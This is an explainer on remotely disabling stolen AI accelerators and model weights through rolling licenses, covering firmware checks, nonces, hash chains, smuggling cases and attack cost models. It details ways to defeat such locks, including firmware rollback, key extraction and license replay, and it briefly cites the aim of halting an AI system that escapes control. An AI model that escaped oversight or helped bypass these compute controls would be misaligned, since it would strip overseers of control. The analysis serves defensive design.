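# Remotely disabling stolen AI chips and model weights with rolling authentication

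## What rolling authentication is and why the device must stop by default

Rolling authentication makes a stolen AI chip useless to the thief by letting the chip run only while it keeps receiving fresh codes from a central party, the issuer. The codes change with time, with use or with each new request, so a code saved last month no longer works. AI chips, also called accelerators, are specialized for training or running AI models and include the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centers. A related method protects model weights, the numbers learned in training and required to run the model. Policy writers mostly call the chip version "offline licensing", and many of them want it for purposes other than disabling stolen chips, such as enforcing export controls or halting dangerous AI projects.

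### One stolen accelerator

Suppose a thief steals one accelerator from a data center. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a license check in enough detail to trace what would happen to the stolen accelerator.

The chip has an allowance of computation it may still do, and licenses add to that allowance. Each license is a small file that identifies one chip and contains a serial number, the number of clock cycles granted (ticks of the chip's internal clock) and the issuer's cryptographic signature. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, enough for a little under six days of work at an assumed two billion cycles a second.

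When the thief plugs the chip in, it first searches its own permanent memory for an unused license. It accepts one only if:

- the device number in the license matches the chip's own;
- the serial number is higher than that of any license the chip has already used;
- the amount granted makes sense (a negative number, for instance, fails);
- the signature matches the contents and comes from the issuer.

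If the rightful owner left one spare license in memory, the chip records the license's serial number, adds its cycles to the meter and runs normally, which gives the thief six days of computing. Each cycle lowers the meter. At zero, the chip halts and searches again for a license. When it finds none, it outputs an error message requesting more and does no further computation until a valid license arrives.

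The thief can forward that request, but the issuer grants licenses only to owners it has approved. It finds the device number on a list of stolen chips, or finds that the applicant has no claim to the chip, so it sends no license and the chip stays halted.

When a thief unplugs the chip to carry it away, the unused part of the current license disappears because the chip loses power. Spare licenses stored on the chip survive, so the number of spares the owner keeps there determines how much work a thief can get from the chip without attacking the lock.

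### Why an "off" command cannot do this job

Letting a chip run until the issuer orders it to shut down after a reported theft would be simpler and would spare honest owners from thinking about licenses, but the order may not reach the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A thief can easily move the chip, unplug its network cable and put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio, and the chip can still compute without the internet.

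The lock therefore has to be a deadman switch, a control that stops the device unless permission keeps arriving. A thief can defeat an off command by shielding the chip from messages, because a chip that receives no command keeps running. Shielding a chip that has a deadman switch makes it stop, because it no longer receives the licenses that permit it to run. Since only the issuer can make a valid license, the thief is left with harder options: forging a license, getting the chip to accept an old one, or altering the chip so that the check no longer matters.

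This protection has two drawbacks. A chip that receives no license cannot distinguish a thief's shielding from a broken cable or a fault at the issuer, so it halts in every case, even when the lawful owner has it. It also halts only once its allowance runs out. An issuer could still stop a chip within reach faster by sending an off command, but the deadman switch also stops chips the issuer cannot reach.

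In offline licensing, a chip needs licenses but not a network connection, because a license is a file that a person can carry in. Petrie's 2024 design lets the owner of isolated chips collect the chips' device numbers and apply for licenses by email or through a web portal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows delivery on physical media. A data center that keeps its machines off the internet for security can therefore run locked chips, though this takes some clerical work.

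### The parts of the lock

*Firmware* is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. Petrie's 2024 design puts the license check in the firmware, so anyone able to load different firmware could remove the check. *Secure boot* prevents this by letting the chip start only with firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature.

Secure boot alone does not stop a thief from reinstalling firmware from before the lock existed, because that firmware also carries a genuine signature. This attack is called rollback. To prevent it, the chip needs a tamper-proof record of the oldest version it may load. It can keep this record in a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can rise but never fall and that keeps its value when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests building one from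 on-chip fuses that burn out in sequence, one for each step. Such a counter suits rare events such as firmware updates or license activations. When used for licenses, it prevents replay, in which someone presents an old valid license a second time.

A *nonce*, a number used once, prevents replay in another way. For each request, the chip generates and sends a new random number, and the issuer makes a license valid only for that number. Last week's license contains last week's number, so the chip rejects it.

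The chip must also distinguish genuine licenses from forgeries, which it can do with either of two families of methods. In *shared-key authentication*, the issuer and the chip hold the same secret number. The issuer combines the secret with the message to compute a short code, and the chip repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. Anyone who reads the secret out of the chip can also compute valid codes. *Public-key signatures* use a pair of linked numbers instead. The issuer signs with a private key that it never shares, and the chip checks the signature with a public verification key, which cannot be used to sign.

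That difference matters because the thief has the chip. Petrie chose public-key signatures for the main 2025 design because the chip then stores no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by scanning it or measuring its electrical emissions. This argument doesn't address an attacker who replaces the key. A thief who substituted their own verification key could sign their own licenses, which is why O'Gara and colleagues wanted the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify.

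*Attestation* sends information the other way, from the chip to the issuer. The chip signs a statement about itself, such as which firmware it runs, and the issuer checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip's public key. In Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator could ask for such a statement before granting more licenses, to confirm that the chip can no longer load old firmware and that its owner is not hoarding licenses. Signing requires a private key on the chip, so a chip may hold a secret for attestation even if it needs none to check licenses. A thief who extracted that key could fake the chip's reports, but the key would not help them make licenses.

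### Why a weight file cannot have the same lock

Everything above depends on a physical chip that does the computation and can stop doing it. The chip compares the numbers and holds the counter, and a thief who wants computation has to get it from that chip. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* describes computing power as detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable in a way that data and algorithms are not. O'Gara and colleagues drew the same contrast, noting that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share around the world.

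Model weights fall on the data side of that line. A readable weight file is a long list of numbers. It carries out no instructions, so it cannot track its own use, check a license, or stop when a usage allowance runs out. A separate program does the arithmetic, and the thief chooses that program and the machine it runs on. The theft may also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place, with no empty server slot like the one a stolen accelerator leaves.

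The owner of model weights can keep them encrypted and let approved hardware obtain the decryption key for short periods, after which access to the key expires. This doesn't switch off the weights themselves, as one would a stolen chip, so it helps only while the thief has nothing but the encrypted copy. Once someone has a readable copy, the issuer can't disable it by withholding the key.

### Where the proposal came from

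An early version, called crypto-fed computation, appeared in a post on the online forum LessWrong by aaguirre, a physics professor at UCSC and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It proposed accelerators that need a steady stream of cryptographic keys and slow to a small fraction of their speed, or stop, without it. The purpose was oversight of AI rather than protection against theft. An outside party could see how much computation was going on, could withhold consent to very large projects, and would have a way to stop an AI system that had escaped control, because the hardware idles by default. The post sketched several ways of supplying the keys, including a "many keys" scheme of one-time codes, and aaguirre, who claimed no expertise in such systems, asked for better ones.

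*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a June 2023 post by another LessWrong author, porby, turned the idea into an outline of regulation. Chips sold for machine learning would accept only signed drivers (the software through which a computer operates its GPU) and would disable themselves unless they received a periodic "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would stop sending it if nobody could show an auditable chain of custody for a chip, or if its owner turned inspectors away. The custody rule would catch stolen chips, since a thief has no such record. The scheme would mostly leave small operators alone, based on porby's reasoning that a company with 16 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators poses far less risk than one with 140,000.

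In the post, porby conceded that an extremely capable adversary who holds both the hardware and the software will eventually get past the lock, and that the lock would mainly be useful with large companies in countries where large companies mostly obey the law. Theft is a much harder case, because the person holding the chip has already broken the law.

A commenter raised two objections. A chip that must contact a regulator would be unusable in installations cut off from the internet, such as those that handle classified or personal data. And whoever controls the authorization signal has a kill switch for any large GPU system, including those that run critical infrastructure. The commenter compared the plan to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that had a built-in back door and never came into wide use. Other participants gave a good answer to the first objection.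 The chip needs a token rather than a connection, so an isolated network can use a signed file stating the hardware number and the period of validity. To the second objection, porby replied that US regulators would control the signal for hardware sold to US entities and that other countries could set up their own agencies. That changes who holds the kill switch in each country but doesn't remove it.

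Policy institutes took up the idea in early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed "operating licenses" for data-center chips. A dedicated security module would make the chip's operation depend on a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The report argued that much of the necessary technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The report also warned that companies do not typically design these commercial products to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a thief would have. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues divided any such scheme into licenses, meters that count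 use, and throttling that limits the chip when no valid license is present. Petrie's 2024 paper credits these two groups with proposing offline licensing and describes their treatment as a broad overview, without the technical details of a specific design.

Petrie's firmware version came out in April 2024 and was meant to be something a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips within a year. Its stated targets included theft and smuggling, since a stolen or smuggled chip would be useless without a valid license. In July, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a far stricter standard for an on-chip check that could enforce licensing among other rules. There should be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device. In August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed that program in *Interim Report* under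 the name Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, with international agreements on AI in mind. The next year, O'Gara and colleagues suggested licenses for chips exported to countries with a heightened risk of theft or diversion, and described research on licensing hardware for AI as "nascent". They named only one related commercial system, Intel On Demand, through which Intel's customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. In September 2025, Petrie proposed moving the check out of firmware and into thousands of small circuits spread across the accelerator, because firmware protections could fail at a single point under a sophisticated physical attack.

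## Deciding which thefts and which thieves the lock must stop

How strong the lock must be depends on who ends up with the chip. Thieves who rob a truck to resell its servers have few ways to attack the lock, while a government that has seized a data center can attack it in a laboratory. Withholding codes disables a stolen chip, but it cannot stop an owner whom the issuer still trusts, or anyone with a readable copy of a model's weights.

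### Chips stolen in transit

Theft in transit is the easiest to stop. A manufacturer can ship chips with no allowance and no stored licenses, and the issuer can hold back the first license until the buyer confirms delivery. Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, agreed in a 2024 interview with Federal News Network that this could work: the intended owner would receive a cryptographic license, and a chip redirected on the way would not run.

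Several recent thefts fit this pattern. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Supermicro (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors have charged six men over that burglary and others, with thefts worth as much as $22 million in total, according to a news digest, *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million*. In July 2025, a truck carrying about $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products disappeared in Reno, Nevada, and police found only the empty trailer two weeks later. On August 29, 2026, a truck disguised as one from a food transport company picked up six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland that were bound for Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* reports that investigators lost track of the truck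 in San Bernardino County.

Oakland police received the report of that theft on September 13, fifteen days after the truck left. During those two weeks, the thief could have used any chips that travelled with spare licenses. Shipping chips without licenses would have prevented any use, no matter how late the report came.

Thieves have also become more violent. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation, describes two attacks in which drivers disabled escort vehicles while the trucks drove on and vanished. International Business Times UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* reports that more than $100 million of data-center equipment has been stolen since June 2026, and describes one $10 million load whose tracker transmitted false coordinates. The total includes copper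 wire, cables and memory, so it overstates the loss of accelerators. False coordinates would not help thieves get past a license check, which doesn't depend on the truck's location.

The lock would not return the load to its owner, and it would leave the thief with the parts that need no license, such as memory modules, drives and cabling. Aarne thought it almost inevitable that thieves will get some handfuls of chips, and considered even a stolen container minor, because large AI projects use tens of thousands of chips. That is reasonable for a government worried about such projects. But a single truckload matters to the company that has just lost $11.4 million of hardware, so a lock meant for that company has to make even one stolen truckload worthless.

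### Chips sold legally and then diverted

The smuggling cases involve much more hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, but not the company itself. According to the indictment, as summarized in Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), two of the three had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. The contractor Willy Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the third man is a fugitive.

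In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, over servers he allegedly sent to China through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). One order in the indictment was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, for about $7.6 million, shipped to Kuala Lumpur and then allegedly to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). In a smaller case from November 2025 involving a front company called Janford Realtor, four defendants allegedly exported hundreds of Nvidia GPUs, including at least 50 H200s (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips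 had entered China (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

A license check alone might not have stopped any of this. The company that ordered the servers looked like a lawful buyer, so it would also have looked like a lawful license applicant. It could have requested licenses from Malaysia and emailed the files to whoever had the chips in China. Offline licensing is practical for isolated data centers because a person can carry a license in by hand, but this also helps smugglers.

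The issuer therefore needs some evidence of where a chip is before it renews a license. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests combining licenses with location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The check requires a network connection, so an issuer that insists on it can't use hand-carried licenses for those chips. The check also relies on the secrecy of the private key that the chip uses to sign its reply. A smuggler who extracted that key could answer from Malaysia on behalf of a chip in China.

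Even so, renewals tied to the chip itself would have made these schemes harder to hide. According to EconoTimes, Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies because the real machines had already gone to China. A December 2025 recording allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers on the eve of a government inspection. In a separate case in Houston, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand. Changing a sticker or label does not change the device number inside a chip, and a dummy has no key to sign a reply.

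Repeating the check also matters, because chips can be moved after they pass inspection. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A one-week license with a location check at each renewal would have exposed the move within a week.

### Dishonest owners and seized data centers

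A dishonest owner may not need to move the chips. It can keep them at the declared address, pass every location check, and rent the computing to a customer whom the issuer would refuse. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes Nvidia partners that set up data centers in places like Malaysia, which customers such as the Chinese company Alibaba could use remotely. Remote use is not smuggling, and a license check would not detect it. The issuer could refuse the next license to stop a use it objected to, but only after someone else discovered that use.

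If an attacker seizes a data center, the issuer will probably know at once and can stop sending licenses the same day, but the attacker has physical control of everything. An attacker who unplugs the machines to ship them home loses the rest of the current allowance. One who keeps the building powered can use up the current licenses, and any others that arrived before the seizure, while their engineers look for a way around the check. Those engineers would have thousands of identical chips to practice on and could ruin many without running out.

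### Copied weights, and weights taken with chips

According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the weights of leading models are the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and are easy for an adversary to deploy once stolen. RAND warns that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Withholding chip licenses helps only if the thief also depends on locked chips, and withholding a decryption key protects only an encrypted copy. Since one theft of a readable copy is enough, most of the protection has to come before the theft. The size of the files helps, since terabytes are hard to move out of a building unnoticed, according to IAPS.

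When a thief takes chips and weights together, the outcome depends largely on whether the machines were running. A server that was unplugged and carried off may hold only encrypted weights on its drives, and its chips will need a license when they start. If the issuer refuses both the license and the decryption key, the thief can use neither the chips nor the weights. A running server has decrypted weights in its working memory. CNAS's December 2024 paper states that the protections in Nvidia's H100 cannot withstand an adversary with physical access, so a thief who seizes a running data center may be able to copy the weights and run them elsewhere. Disabling the seized chips would then reduce the thief's computing power but would not recover the model.

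### How determined the attacker is

CNAS's January 2024 report considered three settings for on-chip controls: minimally adversarial, covertly adversarial and openly adversarial. They differ roughly in how hard the chip's holder will try to defeat the control and whether the holder minds being caught. The report suggested that if officials can inspect the hardware from time to time, it may be enough for a chip to be *tamper-evident*, meaning that any attempt to open it leaves a permanent mark. Without inspections, the chip has to be closer to tamper-proof.

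The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, states that to deter a covert attacker, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain. If a cloud company could gain $10 million by unlocking its chips but would lose $100 million in business if discovered, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. This reasoning fails for stolen chips, because a hijacker already faces prison for the hijacking, will never let an inspector in, and doesn't care what marks the tampering leaves. The lock therefore has to meet the openly adversarial standard for theft, even though the thief may have modest skills. Smuggling involves both kinds of attacker. The front company wants to look honest, but the final buyer in China is beyond the reach of US inspectors and can attack the chip openly.

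Petrie defined the lock's adversaries by their resources. The main one is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project, that has hardware expertise and wants to unlock chips at scale without being noticed. His more ambitious goal is to stop a nation-state that has the chips and attacks them openly. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chip, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. In both cases, the lock must prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so a design can succeed even if a laboratory unlocks a few. Supermicro's disputed inventory shows that such a number is realistic. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight accelerators, a common arrangement, they held nearly 17,000 in total.

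### When breaking the lock pays

A simple cost test connects these attackers to the design of the lock. Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing an attack, *c* the further cost of applying it to each chip, *V* the value of an unlocked chip to the attacker, and *n* the number of chips. The attack pays when

*F* + *nc* < *nV*

If *c* is less than *V*, the attack makes money only if *n* exceeds *F* / (*V* − *c*). If *c* is at least *V*, the attack loses money at any scale. The following figures are illustrative and assume a fixed cost of $20 million and a value of $25,000 per chip.

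| Cost per chip (*c*) | Attack pays above |
|---|---|
| $500 | about 816 chips |
| $5,000 | 1,000 chips |
| $15,000 | 2,000 chips |
| $23,000 | 10,000 chips |
| $100,000 | never |

Raising the fixed cost alone is a weak defense against large thefts. If the attacker spends $500 per chip, the designer would have to raise *F* to $245 million to make an attack on 10,000 chips unprofitable. Raising the cost per chip works at every scale, which is the reason for giving each chip its own secrets, or thousands of separate checks that an attacker must defeat one at a time. Whether physical attacks would cost enough per chip to deter theft depends on the engineering.

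The answer depends heavily on *V*, and $25,000 is low for current hardware. The 27 servers in the Lui indictment work out at about $35,000 per H100, again assuming eight to a server. WIRED found that Nvidia's DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators, costs roughly $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on the black market in China, or about $137,500 per chip. At the black-market price, an attack costing $100,000 per chip would be profitable for a thief with more than about 530 chips to unlock.

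A smuggler can spend less on unlocking a chip than a hijacker can, because the smuggler has to buy it first. Someone who pays $68,750 for a B300 and sells it for $137,500 has $68,750 left to cover unlocking, shipping and bribes. An unlocking cost of $100,000 would end that trade but still leave the hijacker a profit. A lock can therefore be strong enough to stop smuggling but too weak to stop theft of the same chip.

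The test also assumes that the attacker wants to make money. Petrie's secret project wants computing power and may have no other way to get it, so a better test is how many chips its budget could unlock. With $1 billion, a fixed cost of $20 million and a cost of $100,000 per chip, it could unlock at most 9,800 chips, even if it got them for free. This is just short of Petrie's threshold of 10,000. A nation-state could spend more, and the lock may only delay it.

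The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) raised two objections to licensing schemes of this kind, and both can be put in terms of the test. The first is that a single flaw may open every device. If all the chips run the same faulty firmware, an attacker who finds the fault can exploit it on every chip at almost no cost, so *c* falls close to zero. Rohlf concluded that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of devices, for instance because each chip has its own key that someone must extract with special equipment. The iPhone's good security record did not reassure him, because an adversary evading export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

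This objection is stronger across many thefts than it is for any single one. The Oakland load was worth $11.4 million, or perhaps $23 million abroad at double the price, so a gang that spent $20 million on an attack would barely recover the money from that load. But a buyer who handles many loads could pay for the attack once and use it on all of them, and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves already have overseas buyers before they strike. So *n* should be the number of chips in the whole black market. Updates help only partly. An issuer can force lawful owners to repair their chips by refusing licenses to any that still run the faulty firmware, but a chip whose license check has been bypassed needs no license and will never get the update.

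Rohlf's second objection is that unless every GPU covered by the export controls carries the lock, "there is no protection at all", because an adversary will get computing power in the easiest way available. Prices partly support him. Even five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price, according to the WIRED investigation, so buyers are turning to old hardware, which will never have a lock. But buyers also pay double for a B300 server, which they would not do if they could easily get equivalent chips elsewhere. Unlocked chips are therefore a limited and expensive substitute, and a lock on new chips would still reduce what a smuggler can supply.

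The objection matters much less for an owner who fears theft. A company that locks its chips benefits even if other companies don't, provided thieves can tell which loads are locked and choose a different truck. This puts the other companies' shipments at greater risk, so until most new chips have the lock, it may shift some thefts rather than prevent them.

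## Choosing the code: clocks, counters, challenges and signatures

How hard a stolen chip is to unlock depends first on what it must store to recognize a genuine code. The chip must hide a shared secret from the thief, but it only has to prevent changes to a verification key or another public number.

Most of the codes below use a *hash function*, which turns any input into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. Anyone can quickly compute the output from the input, but nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. *HMAC* is a standard way to mix a secret key into a hash so that only someone with the key can compute the result.

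### Codes from a clock or a counter

The most familiar rolling codes are the six-digit numbers that phone apps generate for logging in to websites. The phone and the website's server share a secret, *K*, and both compute the code from *K* and the time. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, published the standard version:

code = HMAC(*K*, ⌊(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>) / *X*⌋)

Here *t* is the current time, *t*<sub>0</sub> is an agreed starting time, *X* is the length of a time step, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The usual step is 30 seconds, but a chip lock would use a day or a week.

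In a lock, the issuer acts as the phone and the chip acts as the server. The issuer computes today's code and sends it to the chip, which computes its own from its copy of *K* and runs if the two match. The issuer can send a month of codes in advance, because the chip rejects each one until its day arrives.

This exchange of roles makes the chip the server, so anyone who steals it has physical access to the hardware that stores the secret key *K*. Anyone who reads *K* can compute every future code, which is why M'Raihi and colleagues require operators to keep the server's keys in a secure area. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract keys from a chip with tools such as focused ion beams. But the login standard requires a different *K* for every device, so a thief who reads one key unlocks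 only one chip.

The chip also needs a clock that the thief can't control. Otherwise, a thief who kept the code for September 1 could reuse it forever by resetting the clock to that date each evening. The standard forbids a server from accepting the same code twice, and a chip could refuse the repeat if it kept a permanent record of the last time step it accepted. But the thief could still slow the clock so that one day's code lasted a month. The clock also needs a battery to keep time while the chip is unpowered.

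The time code is a later variant of a standard that needs no clock. M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, based the code on a counter, *C*, which both sides raise by one after each successful code:

code = HMAC(*K*, *C*)

If some codes go missing, the checking side also tries the next few counter values, up to a fixed look-ahead limit. The chip must keep its counter where nobody can turn it back, and the chip still holds *K*.

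Both standards shorten the result to six or more digits so that a person can type it, and a chip lock should leave that step out. The 2005 standard estimates an attacker's chance of success as

chance = *sv* / 10<sup>*d*</sup>

where *s* is the number of counter values the checker tries, *v* is the number of guesses and *d* is the number of digits. With a look-ahead of 10 and 1,000 guesses, a six-digit code gives the attacker a 1% chance. A website can lock the account after a few failures, but a thief who controls a chip's power may be able to erase its record of failures. Nobody types chip licenses by hand, so the issuer can send the full 160-bit result, which is far too long to guess.

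### Signed licenses with a rising serial number

With public-key signatures, the chip doesn't need to store *K*. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip checks signed licenses using the issuer's verification key, its own device number and the highest serial number it has accepted, all of which it stores. A thief who read all three still couldn't forge a license.

A thief who replaced the chip's verification key could sign their own licenses, and one who changed device numbers could use a single license on thousands of chips. Lowering the recorded serial number would make old licenses valid again, so this record cannot sit in ordinary flash memory, which is easy to rewrite. Having the chip sign the record doesn't solve the problem, because the thief can copy the signed record before using a license and put the copy back afterward.

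Petrie proposed recording used licenses in one-way fuses, like those that block firmware rollback. He estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. His example license lasts a little under six days, so a chip that ran constantly for five years would use about 315 of them. With one fuse per license and 100 spare fuses, each license would have to last at least 18 days, and each unused license on a stolen chip would let the thief run the chip about three times as long.

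Spare licenses are the main weakness of this code. A license that grants clock cycles does not expire, because the chip counts cycles and does not track the date. A spare that a thief finds after two years therefore still works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a signed license with an expiration date. An expiration date would make old spares useless, but the chip would again need a trusted clock.

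In return, delivery is simple, because the issuer can write licenses for a whole data center from a list of device numbers without first receiving messages from the chips.

### Signing a fresh challenge

Licenses can't pile up if the chip accepts only an answer to a question it has just asked. Petrie's 2024 paper offered this method as a fallback for chips without secure memory, and his 2025 design made it the main one. With a device number added, for reasons explained below, the exchange goes as follows:

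1. The chip generates a random nonce *r*, stores it, and sends it out with its device number *d*.
2. The issuer looks up *d*. If the chip is in good standing, the issuer signs the message (*d*, *r*, *a*), where *a* is the allowance it grants.
3. The chip checks the signature, checks that *d* and *r* match its own, and adds *a* to its meter.
4. The chip discards *r* and generates a new nonce for the next request.

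The last step matters because a chip that kept the same nonce would accept the same license again.

In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs the chip gets no computing from it. Under the 2024 design, a spare license would have allowed almost six days of computing. The drawback of the 2025 design is that after a power failure, the lawful owner needs a new license for every chip before it can work.

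The nonce also has to be long enough that it almost certainly won't repeat. Petrie chose 128 bits based on how many licenses an attacker might have collected. He assumed 1,000 security blocks (the small checking circuits) on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years. He gives the total as 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, but those numbers multiply to 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The printed total would fit the 10,000 blocks per chip he uses elsewhere in the paper. The error doesn't affect his conclusion. With the corrected total, the chance that a new nonce matches one from any old license is about 10<sup>−26</sup>. If all billion blocks generated a new nonce every second for a year, the expected number of matches would still be less than one in a billion.

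These figures assume that the nonces are random. If a thief can make the generator repeat earlier nonces, old licenses work again. Petrie proposes combining several random sources on each block. He also sketches a version that needs no randomness, in which each nonce consists of the block's own number and a count of the licenses it has used. Counting daily licenses for five years takes about 1,825 one-way fuses, which he rounds up to 2,000. He notes that burning the fuses depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker may be able to disable.

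The signed message includes the device number *d* because a nonce is a random number and does not show which chip generated it. Petrie describes the license in his main design as valid for a particular nonce. Without *d*, a dishonest owner with 100 approved chips and one stolen chip could submit the stolen chip's nonce as if it came from an approved one, and the resulting license would work on the stolen chip. With *d* in the message, the stolen chip rejects that license because it contains another chip's number. A comment under the forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* describes similar circuits, called toll units, that prevent this substitution by each having their own verification key. The issuer can therefore stop signing for one unit without affecting the rest.

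A data center must send out a nonce before it can receive a license. An isolated data center can use a courier for both, but this takes two trips. With one 16-byte nonce per block, a chip with 1,000 blocks sends out 16 kilobytes for each renewal, close to Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes, and a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes. Petrie expects that operators of isolated sites may worry that this traffic could be used to smuggle out data.

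Checking signatures also takes circuitry. Petrie allows about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, per block. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers that allowance tight once designers add glitch detectors and constant-time circuits, which avoid leaking secrets by taking equally long whatever numbers they process. Checking a signature involves no secret, so the objection about constant-time circuits barely applies to Petrie's main design. It applies more to his shared-key variant, in which issuer and block hold the same 256-bit key and use the AES cipher instead of a signature. Petrie includes some shared-key blocks because quantum computers might one day break common signature methods. His figure of 20 square micrometers for an AES circuit on an older manufacturing process is probably a misprint, since that area would hold only about thirty gates and AES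 needs thousands.

### Challenges from the issuer, and the cost of a false alarm

The challenge can also come from the issuer's side. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for checking a chip's location through a 5G radio built into its package. At random moments, a verifier sends the chip a nonce. The chip replies with its identity and a packet number that rises each round, sealed with a key shared with the verifier. If the reply is genuine and fast enough, the verifier returns a signed lease containing the chip's identity, the packet number and an expiration time. The rising number exposes repeated replies, so the scheme needs neither a synchronized clock nor a random number generator on the chip to prevent replay, though it does need a live connection.

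A lock that checks itself thousands of times must respond to a failed check by withholding permission temporarily, since even a very rare error will eventually reach most chips. An earlier scheme, PowerCATS, permanently erased a chip's key after one failure. The verifier in *5G CATS* rejects about one honest reply in a thousand for being slow, so an honest chip has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 rounds. When Rajaraman and colleagues replayed their simulated timings under the erasure rule, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. With expiring leases, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. The replay used simulated radio links with a single chip on each, so the exact rates may not carry over to a busy data center, but rare errors would still add up over many rounds.

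### Lists and chains of hashes

A chip can also check codes using only a hash function. aaguirre's post *Crypto-fed Computation* describes one such scheme, called "many keys". The issuer picks random keys, combines each with a fixed text, and hashes the result. The manufacturer builds the text and the list of hashes into the chip. To permit some computation, the issuer releases one key. The chip hashes it with the text, looks for the result in its list, grants the amount of computation tied to that entry, and erases the entry. A thief who reads the list cannot recover the keys from the hashes.

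The list of keys is hard to store. Five years of daily keys need 1,825 entries of 256 bits each, or about 467,000 bits, while Petrie estimates that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. Each chip also needs a different list, because otherwise a key released to a lawful owner would also unlock a stolen chip. And the chip stops permanently once it has used the last entry, as aaguirre acknowledged. In the same post, aaguirre suggested letting the chip spend tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet, but was unsure how a chip could tell a real transaction from a faked confirmation.

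A hash chain shrinks the list to a single number. Lamport invented it in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (1981) for logging in to computers over lines that an eavesdropper might tap. He rejected a stored list of 1,000 hashes because both sides would have to keep 1,000 items. According to his later note on the paper, the S/KEY login system and the PayWord payment system are based on the same kind of chain.

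For a chip lock with daily codes, the issuer chooses a secret random number *x* for each chip and hashes it 1,825 times. Writing *H*<sup>*n*</sup>(*x*) for *n* hashes in a row, the manufacturer stores *H*<sup>1825</sup>(*x*) in the chip. The first day's code is *H*<sup>1824</sup>(*x*). The chip hashes it once, sees that the result equals the stored value, grants a day of work and stores the new code in place of the old value. The second day's code is *H*<sup>1823</sup>(*x*), and the last is *x* itself. On every day the test is the same:

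*H*(new value) = stored value

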